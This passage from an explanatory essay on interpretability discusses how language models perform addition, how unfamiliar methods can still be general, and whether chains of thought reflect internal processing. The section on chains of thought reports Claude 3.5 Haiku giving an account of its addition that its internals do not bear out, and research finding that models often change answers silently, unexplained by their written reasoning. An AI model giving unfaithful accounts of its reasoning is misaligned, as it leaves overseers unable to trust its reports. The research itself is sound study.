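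The type of network mattered much less. Even a network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%. The results also suggest that a model may need varied examples, not just many, to learn a general procedure. Extra training could partly make up for a lack of variety. Networks trained on 50 or 100 words eventually developed the abstract mechanism if training continued long after they were getting the answers right.

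Li and Webb found only the first of Llama's three stages in their networks. The networks formed symbol abstraction heads, but then applied the rule by gradually rotating the activity until the right word lay where the output layers would read it. Networks can therefore solve the task in ways other than Llama's.

### How do models add?

In arithmetic, different research groups have described similar models in quite different terms.

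In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connected parts that does the task. To check it, they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many problems. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough.

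Most of these neurons followed simple rules of thumb. One raised the logits of numbers between 150 and 180 whenever the result of a subtraction lay in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. Many neurons each contributed a little to the answer 158, and only their combined effect made it the most likely one. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a store of memorised answers.

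They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy on problems to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Slightly more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they pushed less strongly towards the right answer, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

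Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a slightly newer version of Llama3-8B. They found something much more like an algorithm. These models represent a number as a position on several circles at once, together with a position along a line. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so on the circle of 10, for example, 27 and 37 share a position. To add two numbers, the model combines their turns around each circle:

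| Circle | 27 | 62 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 27 | 62 | 89 |

On a circle with period *T*, a number *a* has the coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). A network can combine two positions with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Nanda and colleagues had found this "clock" method in a tiny network trained on modular addition.

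To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activity for a number with an approximation built only from the circles and the line. The approximation restored the right answer's logit 86% as much as the real activity did. But they couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

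Lindsey and colleagues give another account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92. A parallel path looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in a stored table of single-digit sums and gets a final digit of 5. Together they give 95.

These accounts may be less opposed than they sound. A neuron that reads the circle of 10 could respond to every answer ending in 9, and someone who looked only at that neuron would call it a heuristic. Some of the heuristics could therefore be parts of the clock. Nikankin and colleagues partly disagree, and regard the circles as only part of a more complex mechanism. Both sides have interventions that support their descriptions, but these are not yet enough to decide between a single method and a patchwork of heuristics.

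### Does an unfamiliar method count as a general procedure?

Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to dismiss this as not really adding, because doing so assumes that a model's method lacks generality whenever it differs in substance from the human one. They think human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a method needn't resemble ours to count, though it must be robust and work in new cases.

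The evidence for Claude's parallel paths meets this standard fairly well. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that never mention addition. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

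Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B also reuses its addition mechanism. The same 28 neurons in one layer help it add numbers and answer questions about months and other cyclic concepts. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's summary of its own study, suggests that training favours such reuse because a model has limited parameters for everything it learns.

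Yet the circles in this adder have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base 10, and none that fits a cycle of twelve months. The model therefore still has to convert the sum back into a month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions overall. When the researchers trained the model further on months, its base-10 circles became sharper and it got better at this indirect method.

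A procedure can therefore be general in one respect and tied to the default in another. Llama's adder works for many subjects, but its encoding favours base 10. The same is true of a human method, the column addition that children learn, which has "carry at ten" built in.

The charge of chauvinism doesn't fully answer Nikankin and colleagues. They object that the model gets some ordinary sums wrong, which a robust algorithm would not, rather than that its heuristics are unlike ours. The objection is fair by Millière and Rathkopf's own standard, although a general method would also make mistakes if it encoded numbers noisily. It would help to know how the same neurons behave on other tasks, such as sums in base 9. All three studies of addition looked at short sums in base 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models that split numbers into single digits must use other methods as well.

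### Is a chain of thought evidence of the process?

A model's written account of its reasoning may not match what happened inside it, so it can't safely replace work on the model's internals. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no such procedure inside the model. They explain that it learned to describe addition from the explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way.

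Unlike that explanation, which came after the answer, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so researchers can test its influence by changing the text. Han, Lee and Do (2026) did this in *RFEval* with 7,186 problems and 12 open reasoning models.

A sum can illustrate the method, though the researchers did not use this example. Suppose a model's chain of thought reaches 100 for 27 + 62 in base 9. The researchers would start a new chain with a flawed passage that reaches 89, and let the model continue from there. If the model then answers 89, it is wrong but faithful, because the answer follows from the written reasoning. If the text keeps supporting 89 but the model answers 100, something other than the written reasoning must have produced that answer.

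They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's original reasoning and answer agree.
- After the flawed passage, any change of position comes with an explanation that identifies what was wrong.
- The flawed passage changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Only 24% of outputs for coding problems and 28% for maths were faithful, compared with 70% for legal questions. The researchers suggest that a maths problem forces a model to repair an error to finish, and that it often does so silently. A model's accuracy on a task was almost unrelated to its faithfulness.

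Adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples lowered the faithful share in two families of models, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Rewarding a model for correct final answers does little to keep its written reasoning consistent with those answers.

The 49.7% figure probably makes chains of thought look worse than they are. Under the third condition, a model that points out the planted mistake and returns to its original answer also fails, because the passage didn't change its answer. But most of the failures were unexplained changes of position, which are harder to excuse. The test also measures how a model responds to someone else's error in its reasoning, and the model may behave differently when it reasons undisturbed. Han and colleagues call their measure a behavioural proxy, since it doesn't use the model's activations.

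A chain of thought is better evidence when the model can't do the task without one. In the long additions that Sinha and colleagues set, for example, the model must have done much of the calculation in the text. But the text may still leave out whatever determined each step. A line such as "7 plus 2 is 9" shows that the model added those digits at that point, but not whether it used a stored table, a set of heuristics or the circles.

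### Why can several explanations fit?

Most of these studies ran their main interventions only on problems that the model got right, because wrong answers would have made the results harder to interpret (Yang and colleagues; Nikankin and colleagues; Kantamneni and Tegmark). The findings therefore explain how a model succeeds rather than the failures that make up a counterfactual gap.

A model may also use different circuits for different tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations mattered only for that operation. The circles and line that explained addition well in GPT-J did worse than a generic approximation on multiplying by 1.5 and on solving *x* − *a* = 0. If subtraction and multiplication partly use different neurons, we can't assume that addition in base 9 uses the same ones as addition in base 10.

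The tools also leave much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They traced features in a more readable but imperfect copy of the model, then tested the most important findings on the model itself. Goodfire's researchers had to make the circles many times larger than they naturally are to change Llama's answers about months. They acknowledge that a model's response to such extreme activity may not reflect how it normally works.

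A deeper difficulty, similar to the one Anderson raised about behaviour, is that a network's behaviour may have more than one mechanistic explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the same causal tests.

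To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a way to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. They even matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence to untrained language models that couldn't do this task at all, and the match passed every intervention.

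Internal evidence can still be useful. In the cases above, the translation produced the results, so a finding deserves more trust when the translation is simple and the researchers fixed it before running the test. Copying the output of a few heads from one prompt to another, as Yang and colleagues did, involves hardly any translation. A finding also deserves more trust if it predicts what the model will do on problems not used in the search, including which ones the model will get wrong.

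### An internal test of base-9 addition

Researchers could apply these methods to the sum 27 + 62. They would need an open model that sometimes gets base-9 sums right, and two prompts that differ only in the base they name. They could then copy the model's activity for the word "nine" from the base-9 run into the base-10 run. If the answer changed from 89 to 100, the model would have an internal representation of the base that controls the sum, as a general procedure requires.

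Researchers could then find out which general procedure the model used. A model that converts to base 10 should encode 25, 56 and their total, 81. If researchers changed the encoded total to 82, the answer should become 101 in base 9. A model that adds column by column in base 9 need not encode these numbers, but changing its representation of the carry should change the left-hand digits.

The wrong answers would be the most interesting. When the model writes 89 for the base-9 sum, researchers could look for parts that push towards 100 and parts that push towards 89. If switching off the second group made the model answer correctly, stored knowledge of base 10 had been hiding a working procedure for base 9, as memorised answers hid one in the small networks that Nanda and colleagues studied. Researchers would have to switch off the same parts for hundreds of new sums, and in base 7 too, because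 with enough parts to choose from, they could nearly always find some whose removal fixes a particular answer.

If researchers found nothing in the model that pushed towards 100, that would favour a default-specific procedure. It would be weaker evidence than a positive result, because tools that explain a quarter of prompts could easily miss a procedure that is there.
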